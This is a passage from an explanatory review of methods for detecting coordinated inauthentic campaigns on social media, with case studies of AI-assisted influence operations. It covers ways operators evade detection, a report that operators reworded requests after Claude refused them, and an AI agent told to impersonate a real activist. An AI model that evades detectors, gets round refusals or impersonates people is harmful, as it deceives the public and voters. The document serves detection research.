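- Keep the date of each action and redraw the hour from the account's usual daily routine.
- Redraw the time from the moments at which anyone acted on the same item, which allows for posts that go viral.

They applied each version to seven types of action in 26 known campaigns. With the simplest model, the coordination was strong enough for fast statistical tests to detect in 84 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent with the last model. Treating more of the shared timing as ordinary behavior is fairer to genuine users, but it can also mean missing a campaign.

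The two simplest models recovered the campaigns best, but they also found too much synchrony among genuine users. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that the test data partly explain these results. The dataset's makers collected at most 100 posts from each genuine account, all from the campaign's dates and hashtags, so genuine users look different from campaign accounts for reasons unrelated to coordination. Campaigns that hid their timing better may also be missing from the data because the platform never caught them.

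The same paper calculates when a campaign is detectable. It models the campaign as a group of *k* accounts hidden among *n*, and gives each pair of accounts a score of −ln(*p*) − 1, which averages zero if the accounts are independent. The campaign's signal is the average score of the pairs within the group. For small groups, no test is reliable when the signal is below roughly √(2 ln(*n*/*k*)/(*k* − 1)), and the fast tests in the paper need a signal of about √*n*/(*k* − 1). For large groups, both limits fall to about √2 × *n*/*k*².

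With 50 campaign accounts among 10,000, these limits are 0.47 and 2.04. To reach the higher limit, a typical pair within the group needs a p-value of about 0.05, compared with 0.37 for independent accounts. With 500 campaign accounts, a signal of 0.057 is enough, which corresponds to a typical p-value of 0.35. A large group can therefore be detectable even when each pair looks almost independent. By the same arithmetic, an operator could hide 500 accounts much better by splitting them into ten groups that never act on the same items. The formulas assume that the pairs' scores are independent, which is not strictly true when two pairs share an account.

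A tight cluster does not prove that there is a campaign. Real people form dense groups for many reasons, and an algorithm designed to find the densest group will always find one. In almost every dataset, Iannucci and colleagues found groups that were significantly denser than expected by chance, whether or not those groups were the campaign. Under the simplest null model, detection was theoretically impossible in six cases. The algorithms still returned a significantly dense group in all six, and none of those groups contained more campaign accounts than a random selection would have.

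### Several traces at once, and accounts that change

A campaign may push hashtags one month and links the next, so a detector that uses only one type of behavior can miss it. Luceri and colleagues combined five types: shared reposts, shared links, hashtag sequences, very fast reposts and similar text. Their combined network connects two accounts if any of the five connects them.

Silva and colleagues multiply the p-values for different traces, so that several moderately unusual similarities can add up to strong evidence. If two accounts have a p-value of 0.04 for hashtags and 0.03 for links, the product is 0.0012. This exaggerates the evidence, because the product of two numbers below one is always smaller than either number. If the two traces were independent, the correct combined p-value would be about 0.009. The exaggeration does no harm if the analyst uses the product only to rank accounts.

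When the traces are merged, operators can hide a campaign by making their accounts like or follow random strangers, which adds many meaningless links. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a multiplex network, which keeps a separate layer for each type of action. Random likes then add noise to the layer for likes but not to the layer for hashtags. A clustering algorithm searches for groups with strong links across the layers.

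They also replace the time window with a weight that fades gradually. For each item that two accounts both shared, and each interval Δ*t* between one account's action and the other's next one, the link between them grows by

e^(−βΔ*t*)/(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of accounts that shared the item, and β sets how fast the weight fades. Suppose the weight halves every ten minutes and 11 accounts shared a link. Two of them that shared it one minute apart add 0.093 to their connection, while two that shared it an hour apart add only 0.0016. If only three accounts shared the link, two that did so one minute apart add 0.47. Each layer can have its own β, since people may repost within seconds but take hours to pick up a hashtag.

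This approach was among the most dependable in a comparison of 20 methods on the same 26 campaigns. With four layers, it had the best average rank for producing large clusters that consisted mostly of campaign accounts. A simpler method that looked for synchronized mentions of the same accounts came a close second on that measure and ranked first on the average of all six measures.

In theory, combining *M* equally informative and independent traces lowers the signal needed for detection by a factor of √*M*, so four traces would halve it. The gain in the 2026 study was smaller. A typical pair of accounts coincided in only one or two of the seven types of action, and different parts of a campaign used different tactics. The combined data recovered less of the campaigns than the best single traces did, because a trace that a campaign does not use mainly adds noise.

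Accounts also change their behavior over time. An operator may buy an old account that posted about cooking and use it for politics. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) looks for such shifts by writing each account's history as a string of symbols. A new post is T, a repost is r, a reply is p, and a dot marks a long pause, so "p.T.r" stands for a reply, a post and a repost with long pauses between them. A second string records whether each post contained text, links, images or other elements.

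They cut the strings wherever the account was inactive for more than an hour and measure how much each session differs from the one before. One of their measures relies on file compression. If *C*(*x*) is the length of *x* after compression, the distance between sessions *x* and *y* is

(*C*(*xy*) − the smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)) / the larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)

When the second session repeats the habits of the first, the two compressed together take up hardly more space than one alone, so the distance between them is close to zero. The method counts how often an account's distances fall into each of ten ranges, separately for actions and content, which gives 20 numbers that describe how the account tends to change. It then labels the account based on the known accounts with the most similar numbers.

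Genuine users usually changed moderately from one session to the next. Some bots barely changed, while others changed drastically, perhaps because someone had repurposed them. Accounts in the same campaign changed in similar ways, but the pattern differed between campaigns. The method can therefore recognize more members of a campaign when some are already known, but it is less clear that it would recognize a new campaign.

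### How well do these methods find campaigns?

Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) examined the difference between known and new campaigns in an early large test, *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*. They used more than 160 million tweets from ten state-linked campaigns and four genuine communities: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academic security researchers and a random set of users. They included politicians, who also coordinate their messages, because comparing campaigns only with random users would have made the task too easy.

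The researchers built six networks for each day, based on reposts within the community and on shared text, reposts, hashtags, mentions and links. Five of the six counted only actions within a minute of each other. The researchers summarized each network with seven statistics, such as the number of accounts and the size of the largest cluster, and trained a standard classifier on the resulting 42 numbers. It classified whole communities, rather than individual accounts, by whether their activity looked like a campaign.

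The classifier was scored with F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is high only if both are high. It scored 0.98 on later activity from campaigns it had already seen. On campaigns it had never seen, the best score was 0.71, with a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.60. Campaigns made up a third of the cases in that test, so flagging everything would have scored 0.50. When campaigns made up only a ninth of the cases, the score fell to between 0.40 and 0.52, depending on whether the networks covered a week or a day.

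Some of the classifier's errors happened because many legislators posted about the same event at once. Around the State of the Union address in February 2019, it mistook Congress for a coordinated campaign, and it made the same mistake with the UK Parliament on Remembrance Sunday. Each campaign also coordinated in its own way, so examples of old campaigns were of little help in detecting new ones.

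Newer methods report a wide range of scores, but the tests differ in what the method knew beforehand.

| Method | What it had to find | What it knew beforehand | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vargas and colleagues | Activity of unseen campaigns | Examples of other campaigns | F1 of 0.71 at best |
| Luceri and colleagues, combined network | Accounts from six countries' campaigns | No training examples | F1 of 0.77, AUC of 0.84 |
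| Luceri and colleagues, trained classifier | Accounts from several campaigns at once | Labeled accounts | F1 of 0.83, AUC of 0.95 |
| Ariyarathne and colleagues | Accounts in 32 campaigns | The labels of all other accounts in the same campaign's data | Mean F1 of 0.88 |
| Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä | Accounts in 26 campaigns | The number of campaign accounts | Median F1 of 0.62 for the best trace |
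| Silva and colleagues | Accounts in nine campaigns | No training examples | Mean AUC of about 0.75 |

The 0.88 for behavior change is well above the 0.76 that the best older method reached on the same data. It does not show that detectors now exceed 0.71 on unseen campaigns, because an investigator facing a new operation has no labeled members to start from. The 0.62 is perhaps closer to that situation, although the investigator would not know the number of accounts either. The best median score of the 20 earlier methods on the same campaigns was 0.39.

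Averages also hide large differences between campaigns. The best version of Silva and colleagues' method separated one Venezuelan campaign's accounts from genuine users almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0 after rounding. For one of the Iranian campaigns its AUC was 0.34, so it tended to rank genuine users as more suspicious than the campaign's accounts. These figures exclude accounts with too little activity to compare. Only about half of the roughly 9,800 campaign accounts in the nine datasets had shared enough reposts, hashtags or links to receive a score.

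All of these tests used old Twitter data in which campaign accounts were far more common than they are on a real platform. Later sections examine what that means for genuine users who come under suspicion, and whether the signals still work when capable AI agents run the accounts.

### Friendships as evidence

Graph-based Sybil defense examines friendships between accounts, which even accounts with little activity can have. In the Sybil attack Douceur described, an attacker can keep adding false identities, but friendships with real people are harder to create in bulk because each one requires somebody's consent. The defense therefore assumes that fake accounts can befriend one another freely but can obtain only a few links to real people. Researchers call these links attack edges.

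A random walk shows why the number of attack edges matters. The walk starts at a trusted account, moves to one of its friends at random, then to one of that friend's friends, and so on. Imagine 10,000 real accounts with 20 friendships each, and 1,000 fakes that have 50 friendships with them in total. The real accounts have 200,000 friendship ends, 50 of which lead to a fake. At each step, the walk has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of moving to a fake, so only about one in 400 ten-step walks reaches one.

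Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues built on this idea in *SybilGuard* (2006), a design for networks with no central operator. Each participant sends long random routes through the friendship graph and accepts another participant if their routes cross. Routes that start among real people tend to meet, while a route from a fake must first pass through one of the few attack edges. In a network of *n* participants, each attack edge can still let in a number of fakes that grows roughly with √*n* × log *n*.

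*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) adapts the approach for a company that can see the whole graph. Its method, SybilRank, places a fixed amount of trust on accounts that staff have verified. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. SybilRank stops after a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of accounts, because trust would eventually spread to the fakes. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that popular accounts gain no advantage, and sends the lowest-ranked accounts to human reviewers.

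When the Spanish social network Tuenti tried SybilRank, about 90 percent of the 200,000 accounts the system ranked as most suspicious deserved suspension. Only about 5 percent of the accounts that Tuenti's staff inspected based on user reports were fake. This is strong evidence that SybilRank worked against the fakes of that time, many of which had few real friends.

The method fails when real people accept friend requests from strangers. If the 1,000 fakes in the example had five real friends each, a walk would have a 1 in 40 chance of crossing at every step, and more than a fifth of ten-step walks would reach a fake. For *The Socialbot Network* (2011), Boshmaf and colleagues ran about 100 automated accounts on Facebook for eight weeks. People accepted the bots' friend requests at rates of up to 80 percent, most readily when they already had friends in common with the bot. *Uncovering Social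 Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) found that most fakes on the Chinese network Renren had befriended only ordinary users, so they did not form a separate region of the graph.

Hijacked accounts are even harder to detect because they keep their real owners' friends. Real people who secretly take money to post also have ordinary sets of friends. Genuine users can look suspicious if they have just joined, or if they belong to a close community with few outside friends and the company has verified nobody in it. On services such as X and Instagram, anyone can follow anyone, so a follow is much weaker evidence than a friendship that both sides have accepted.

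SynchroTrap, a system that Facebook adopted in the early 2010s, avoided these problems by returning to what accounts do. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) described it in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*. It compared actions such as liking a page, uploading a photo or installing an app, and counted two actions as a match if they involved the same target or the same internet address at about the same time. The similarity of two accounts was the number of matching actions divided by the total number of distinct actions the two had taken. SynchroTrap grouped accounts that stayed similar over time, so it is, as Pacheco and colleagues note, a special case of their general procedure.

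Facebook and Instagram used SynchroTrap in five applications. Within one month it uncovered more than two million malicious accounts and 1,156 large attack campaigns. It could catch hijacked accounts as well as fakes because it did not rely on who an account's friends were. An operator could escape it by spreading the actions out over time or over more targets, but each account would then deliver fewer likes to any one customer in a given week. That limit matters to somebody selling likes in bulk, but less to an operation that needs only a few hundred believable accounts.

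## How often would detectors accuse genuine people?

A detector can judge almost every account correctly and still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags, because genuine accounts far outnumber covert ones. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 0.1 percent, or 100,000, belong to covert networks. A detector with 90 percent recall flags 90,000 of them. If its false-positive rate (the share of genuine accounts it wrongly flags) is 1 percent, it also flags 999,000 genuine accounts. About 8 percent of the 1.09 million flagged accounts are covert.

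| False-positive rate | Covert accounts flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90,000 | 999,000 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90,000 | 99,900 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 90,000 | 9,990 | 90% |

If π is the share of accounts that are covert, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate, then

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

The table keeps recall fixed for simplicity, but a stricter threshold usually misses more covert accounts. Precision also depends on π, which no platform knows. If only 0.01 percent of accounts were covert, precision in the last row would fall from 90 to 47 percent.

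With a 1 percent false-positive rate, automatic bans would remove 11 genuine users for every covert account. Even at 0.01 percent, about 10,000 genuine users would lose their accounts. Human review helps, but at five minutes per account, the 1.09 million accounts flagged at the 1 percent rate would take about 50 people a year to review. If reviewers judged 90 percent of the flagged covert accounts and 5 percent of the flagged genuine ones to be covert, the platform would remove 81,000 covert accounts and about 50,000 genuine ones. Reviewers will do better with evidence that the detector did not use, such as device records, because a reviewer who sees only the similar posts that led to the flag is likely to repeat the detector's error.

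It is hard even to show that a false-positive rate is this low. If a detector flags none of *n* genuine accounts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. To demonstrate a rate below 0.01 percent, a platform would need to test the detector on about 30,000 accounts that it knows are genuine, without a single one being flagged.

### Honest groups that look coordinated

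Coordination detectors flag groups, so one error can affect a whole community. Activists and fans often post similar things at the same time. Members of a diaspora may also look coordinated because they read the same few news sites in their own language, mark the same anniversaries and have few ties to other users. Even people with nothing in common share the same article after an earthquake. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this unplanned synchrony to shared emotions and identities. In their survey, Mannocci and colleagues found no work on coordination that is authentic, spontaneous and harmless.

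Genuine groups can look more coordinated than real campaigns. When Iannucci and colleagues combined seven types of action in their 26 datasets, one of their main methods flagged mostly genuine accounts. Median precision was between 4 and 22 percent, depending on the null model, and the flagged accounts were 1.5 to 3.8 times as synchronized as the campaign's accounts. Precision would probably be even lower on a whole platform, where campaign accounts are much rarer.

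Detectors falsely accuse some groups more often than others. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) inserted invented campaigns into real data from up to 195 Telegram channels covering the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They set each detector's threshold to catch 80 percent of the campaign's channels and counted the genuine channels it flagged. A detector that compared the meaning of posts flagged at most 0.3 percent of genuine channels when each campaign channel pushed its message four times a day. When the campaign posted once a day and each channel used its own voice, the detector flagged 16.6 percent of genuine channels. It flagged 30 percent of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics, 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli channels.

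A detector that compared wording had a different bias. During the war of June 2025 it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5 percent) and 8 percent of the Palestinian and Arab ones. With so few Israeli channels the comparison is rough, but it shows that one community's false-positive rate can be much higher than the average. The channels most at risk were those that relay the same news agencies or echo the same government. Nobody has reliable labels for Telegram, so some of the channels that echo a government may really have been coordinating.

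### What a control group changed

A comparison with ordinary users can overturn a finding of coordination. Wang and colleagues had combined each state's campaign accounts and reported deliberate, strategic interaction among thirteen states. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) reexamined the claim in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, using 26 campaigns. The totals again looked suspicious, because accounts from the Egyptian and Emirati campaigns seemed connected to Qatar's, and Iran's to Cuba's.

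The researchers then added users who had discussed the same topics over the same period. They gave each account a score for its contact with another state's accounts:

(*s*/*a*) × (*s*/*p*)

Here *s* is the number of times the account reposted or replied to the other state's accounts, *a* is its total number of reposts or replies, and *p* is the number of original posts by the other state's accounts. Suppose the other state's accounts published 100 posts. An account that reposted ten of them scores 0.05 if it made 20 reposts in all, but 0.001 if it made 1,000. Accounts therefore no longer look suspicious merely because they repost a lot.

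Pantè and colleagues compared campaign accounts with the ordinary users on their scores and on similarities in hashtags, links and text. They ran 197 tests and found no statistically significant difference. For the Egyptian and Emirati accounts and the Qatari ones, the p-values were 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large almost half the time. Ordinary users who discussed the same subjects had connections similar to those of the campaign accounts.

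This removes the evidence for joint operations but doesn't prove that no states cooperated. Qatar's campaign had only 29 accounts in the data, so the test could have missed modest cooperation. The researchers also chose the ordinary users by their hashtags, which may have made the comparison group too broad or too narrow.

### Labels from past takedowns

Researchers usually label an account covert if a platform has removed it for taking part in a campaign, and genuine otherwise. Both labels can be wrong. If a platform has found 60 of 100 covert networks, a detector trained on those 60 might recognize 54 of them but only 10 of the other 40. Its measured recall would be 90 percent, but its true recall would be 64 percent. Any accounts from the 10 newly recognized networks that appear in the test data would count as false positives, lowering the detector's score even though it classified them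 correctly.

The bias can also grow over time. If the platform removes whatever the detector finds, those removals become the next set of training examples, and networks that behave differently from those already caught stay out of the data.

Other labels have similar problems. Mannocci and colleagues note that many studies use suspensions as a sign of harm and automation scores as a sign of false identity. But some bots openly declare that they are automated, and trolls often post by hand. For the 2019 UK election, Di Marco and colleagues used labels that marked accounts as coordinated if they had links among the most similar 1 percent. They caution that these labels do not show whether the accounts were authentic. Simulated campaigns avoid the problem because their makers know every member, but the simulations may not resemble real campaigns.

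### When genuine people use AI

Automation and machine-like writing used to be useful warning signs because they were rare among ordinary people, but that is changing quickly. *r/ADHD* (2026) used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text, to check posts from a Reddit community for people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, sampling 100 posts of more than 50 words from each year. Pangram flagged none of the 400 posts from 2020 to 2023, 6 of the 100 from 2024 and 21 of the 100 from 2025, including posts it judged to be only partly AI-written. People who struggle to organize a long post have an honest reason to ask an AI assistant for help.

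Genuine users' use of AI makes even a detector that identifies AI-written text perfectly less useful for finding covert accounts. Suppose every covert account in the opening example writes with AI. If one in a thousand genuine users does too, half of the accounts the detector flags are covert. If one in five does, the detector flags about 20 million genuine users, and only 0.5 percent of the flagged accounts are covert.

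Other signals could also implicate genuine people. An immigrant might ask ChatGPT to hide a foreign writing style before posting in a local group, as the Russian operators that OpenAI exposed did. If thousands of shoppers use one AI agent, their orders may come from the same data center and favor the same product. Customers of one trading assistant may buy the same share within seconds of one another. These shoppers and traders could look coordinated even if they had never heard of one another.

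AI assistance may also make genuine users' posts more alike. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that simulated channels written by one language model were about 40 times as similar in meaning as real ones, so an inserted campaign no longer stood out. The effect should be smaller on a real platform, where users have different interests and use different models.

### Can detectors recognize AI text in short posts?

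The best commercial detectors do well on longer passages. Jabarian and Imas (*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, 2025) found near-zero error rates for Pangram, while open-source detectors misclassified up to 78 percent of human text. Chicago Booth notes that their test included reviews of 80 to 130 words and passages of under 50. The Decoder reports that Pangram's error rates on short texts mostly stayed below 1 percent, but two other commercial detectors struggled with very short samples (*Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests study reveals*).

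Epoch AI tested the same three commercial products on human writing, plain AI text and AI text that imitated a particular author. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an authors style* reports that two of them flagged none of 495 human passages, while the third flagged 3.8 percent. No errors in 495 passages is a good result, but the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent, which would mean wrongly flagging about 600,000 genuine accounts in the opening example. Detection rates fell sharply when the AI imitated an author's style.

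Short posts are difficult because many detectors average a score over a text's tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. With fewer tokens the average varies more, so more human posts cross a fixed threshold by chance. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive the size of this effect for a detector whose average score on human text does not depend on length. If a threshold gives a false-positive rate of α at *n*₀ tokens, the rate at *n* tokens is

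1 − Φ(*z* × √(*n*/*n*₀))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. A threshold with a 5 percent rate at 200 tokens should therefore flag 36 percent of human texts at 10 tokens. For the open-source detector Binoculars, Janga and Zhan measured 29 percent.

A separate threshold for each text length brings the rate of false accusations back to 5 percent, but Binoculars then catches only 11 percent of AI texts at 10 tokens, 22 percent at 50 and 59 percent at 200. Janga and Zhan suggest that detectors should return "not enough text" when a text is too short, and that nobody should judge a person solely on a detector's result for a short text. Their study covers three open detectors and text from two small models, so it does not show how well commercial products work.

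In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) tested detectors on short posts about disasters. A detector designed for social media flagged 39.0 percent of the AI posts and 37.8 percent of the human ones. Fourteen other configurations did little better than chance, or worse, at ranking AI posts above human ones. Retraining the social media detector on disaster posts helped, but much of the improvement came from superficial differences such as hashtags, repost markers and length. Zhou and Zhan counted human posts proofread by AI as human, since an earthquake victim may use a language model to correct or translate a call for help. A filter that rejected machine-like text could hide that call from rescuers.

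Detectors make errors on edited text even when the documents are long. *Style as a Confound* (2026) examined 135,389 pairs of academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, before and after professional editing. False-positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent across 13 detectors, and the same edits raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. Labels for partly AI-written text are also riskier than a plain "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on essays written before ChatGPT. GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts and included less certain ones.

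An imperfect detector can still estimate how common AI text is. If a detector with recall *R* and false-positive rate *F* flags a share *f* of posts, the true share is about (*f* − *F*)/(*R* − *F*). For example, if recall is 59 percent, the false-positive rate is 5 percent, and the detector flags 16 percent of posts, then about 20 percent are AI-written, though the estimate doesn't identify which ones. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) corrects its estimates for both kinds of error, partly by checking its detectors on web pages from before 2022.

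### Strict thresholds or speed before an election?

The main argument for acting quickly is that campaigns are often short and concentrated around critical events. If a platform takes three weeks to confirm a network that appeared ten days before a vote, it removes the network too late to protect voters. A strict threshold also harms the people who keep seeing a deceptive campaign while the platform waits for more evidence.

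An activist group wrongly banned in the last week of a campaign cannot make up the lost time. Mannocci and colleagues warn that authorities or platforms could use detection tools to silence minorities. The pressure to act quickly is also greatest when genuine supporters are most active and synchronized, so false positives are likely to rise when reviewers have the least time to catch them.

How certain a platform should be depends on what it plans to do. If *p* is the probability that an account is covert, *B* the harm prevented by acting against a covert account and *C* the harm done by acting against a genuine one, acting is worthwhile when

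*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

If permanently banning a genuine user does nine times as much harm as banning a covert account prevents, a ban is justified only when the account is at least 90 percent likely to be covert. Temporarily leaving an account's shares out of trending lists does less harm, so weaker evidence can justify it. However, leaving out shares can still distort an election if the affected accounts mostly support one side.

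The benefit of speed also varies. Di Marco and colleagues found that coordinated accounts had limited influence on how posts spread in the 2019 UK election, whereas several state-backed campaigns were at least as well placed to spread posts as the most central users. These results concern reach, which doesn't necessarily change how people vote.

Faster appeals would reduce the conflict. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models can summarize evidence for human reviewers and draft explanations for users. It also cites evidence that some older chat models labeled too much content as abusive, so a reviewer who relies on a model's summary may inherit its bias. Appeals are especially hard in coordination cases, because a fan cannot easily prove that she acted independently when the platform keeps its evidence secret.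 The number of successful appeals gives the platform a rough idea of how often it is wrong, but a low number may only mean that genuine users gave up.

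## What have AI-run campaigns looked like, and what gave them away?

Researchers have tested most detectors on campaigns that predate capable language models. Since 2023, platforms, AI companies and journalists have exposed dozens of campaigns that used AI in some way. People still made the important decisions in most of these campaigns, and the evidence that exposed the campaigns often came from sources other than their public posts.

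### Two early cases

In 2023, Yang and Menczer of Indiana University described a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. Their paper, *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, calls the network fox8, after one of the websites it promoted. The operators had not checked what their software posted, so the accounts tweeted ChatGPT's refusals, which often contained the phrase "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase, set aside the many people who were openly quoting ChatGPT, and traced the remaining accounts to the network.

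The fox8 accounts had invented profiles and stolen pictures, and they replied to and reposted one another. Detectors of AI-written text could not reliably distinguish them from human accounts, but their dense connections made them identifiable once someone knew where to look. A slightly more careful operator would have filtered out the AI model's refusals, so we can infer little from fox8 about how many similar networks were active at the time.

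In the second case, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from late 2024 to early 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They did not tell the forum's users. Some accounts claimed to belong to a rape survivor, a trauma counselor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used a model to guess the other person's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from past posts, so that the reply could appeal to that person.

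The researchers said they had read every comment before it was posted, so this was AI persuasion under human supervision. They eventually disclosed the experiment to the forum's moderators, who made it public in April 2025. Reddit said it had detected many of the accounts while the experiment was running, but the people arguing with the accounts had raised no general alarm in about four months.

The researchers reported in a draft that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. They dropped their plan to publish after an outcry. Members of r/changemyview ask to be persuaded, so the figure probably overstates how persuasive the same comments would be elsewhere.

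### People run the campaign and AI helps

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (2026) describes two campaigns in which people did most of the work. OpenAI named one "Dark Clark", after an invented persona, Mia Clark. Its operators, who appeared to be in Russia, mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they also used it for some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

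The operators behind the Clark persona ran a research center that supposedly studied relations between India and Latin America, and they hired salaried researchers. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, reports that OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the center, many of them original research. The employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. A search for fake personas or copied text would not have flagged them, because they were real people doing honest work.

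In the campaign's biggest success, the operators posed as an education authority in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that a Peruvian news outlet reported one such event. The story reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

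Because of that reaction, OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, the highest rating it has given any campaign. Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, proposed the scale in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution. The scale rates reach because investigators can rarely measure whether a campaign changed anyone's mind.

| Category | How far the material spreads |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
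| 2 | Several platforms without spreading beyond the first community on each, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Beyond social media, for example into the press or broadcasting |
| 5 | Prominent people repeat or respond to it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

A single event can decide a campaign's rating. Dark Clark reached Category 5 because one politician responded to one story, though the rest of the campaign may have achieved much less. The operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warns against taking their claims of success at face value.

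The operators' reports also gave OpenAI an unusually clear view of the campaign. OpenAI would not have seen these reports if the operators had written them in an ordinary word processor. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators had used AI as a shortcut and that "it helped get them caught".

OpenAI calls the other campaign "Bogus Bylines". Operators in Iran used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict and pitch them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets, published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. Seven freelancers who write occasionally for different outlets leave few of the traces that a coordination detector compares.

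The same operators produced batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2. The articles had an advantage because real editors had chosen to publish them for an existing readership. Linvill thinks AI made a difference here, because a few years earlier an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English that such outlets would accept.

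### Automated production lines

Some operators have automated most of the writing and publishing but still decide what the campaign is for. One man in rural Bangladesh built a system that Anthropic calls GTG-54006. His program prompted Claude to write fabricated news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 descriptions of images for another AI model to draw. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions, or about 100 batches.

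The system turned the stories into audio and video, and a second program scheduled uploads to YouTube about a month ahead. The operator said the material was for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, aimed at rural supporters of the Awami League, the party that lost power in Bangladesh's 2024 uprising. Anthropic found no evidence that the party directed or paid for the work.

This operation was heavily automated but had little autonomy. The program repeated one procedure and did not respond to what viewers said, unlike the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe. The rigid format also made the requests easy to recognize. Anthropic found the activity during its own investigations and shared indicators with other companies, including the format of the output.

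Anthropic rated the campaign Category 3 because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms. It found no sign that the videos spread further, and it could not identify all of the channels. If the operator controlled all the channels, the campaign would better fit Nimmo's definition of Category 2.

GTG-84005 was a more ambitious product, a platform for manipulating elections, mainly in Malaysia. Anthropic links it to a technology company in Istanbul, which sold access to the platform. Its developers used Claude to build software that managed about a thousand fake X accounts, made them look established before use and tracked their likes and views. The software also combined census data with millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty.

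The operators of a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse took articles from real Malaysian outlets and from Russian and Chinese state media, had a model rewrite them, and published them as independent reporting. They also made up allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. Claude refused some of their requests, including one involving a document it had identified as defamatory, but the operators reworded their requests and kept building the operation.

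Anthropic found the account through its internal detection systems and used what it recovered to map the rest of the operation. It rated the campaign Category 2. The platform's dashboards showed millions of views for one official's account, but customers could set how many artificial views a target should receive, and one request was for a million. These counts measure what the platform delivered and may not reflect how many people saw a post.

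An Israel-based network that Meta removed in the first half of 2026 used software to automate the conversation around its posts. The network had 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Its main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organizations and activists, while clusters of simpler accounts commented on their posts. The software sent requests to a commercial AI service, which generated comments to fit each post. According to Meta, the operators called this method "Mother-Child".

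The network criticized candidates before France's 2026 municipal elections, spread anti-government messages in Iran and Angola, and aimed a small cluster of bots at the New York mayoral race. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of its Instagram accounts, and about 32,500 followed at least one of its Pages. Meta does not say how many of those followers were genuine.

Relevant, varied comments avoid the repetition that exposed older botnets, but the "children" still had to engage with the same "mothers", like the amplifiers in the Iranian network on Instagram. Meta says it found the network while investigating suspected coordinated activity in the region, but doesn't specify which signals led to it.

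### Agents that talk to people or run the accounts

Anthropic linked another case, GTG-84006, to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators told a shared AI agent that it was now a specific, real activist and had it read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to learn his style. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realize AI was involved. It also sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 people at once.

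Anthropic put this small campaign in Category 2, but its contacts would have trouble detecting it. They had reason to trust the person they thought they were talking to, and private conversations leave few public traces. The people behind the campaign didn't share account infrastructure or show visible signs of coordination. Anthropic connected at least four of them to the group's official media outlets.

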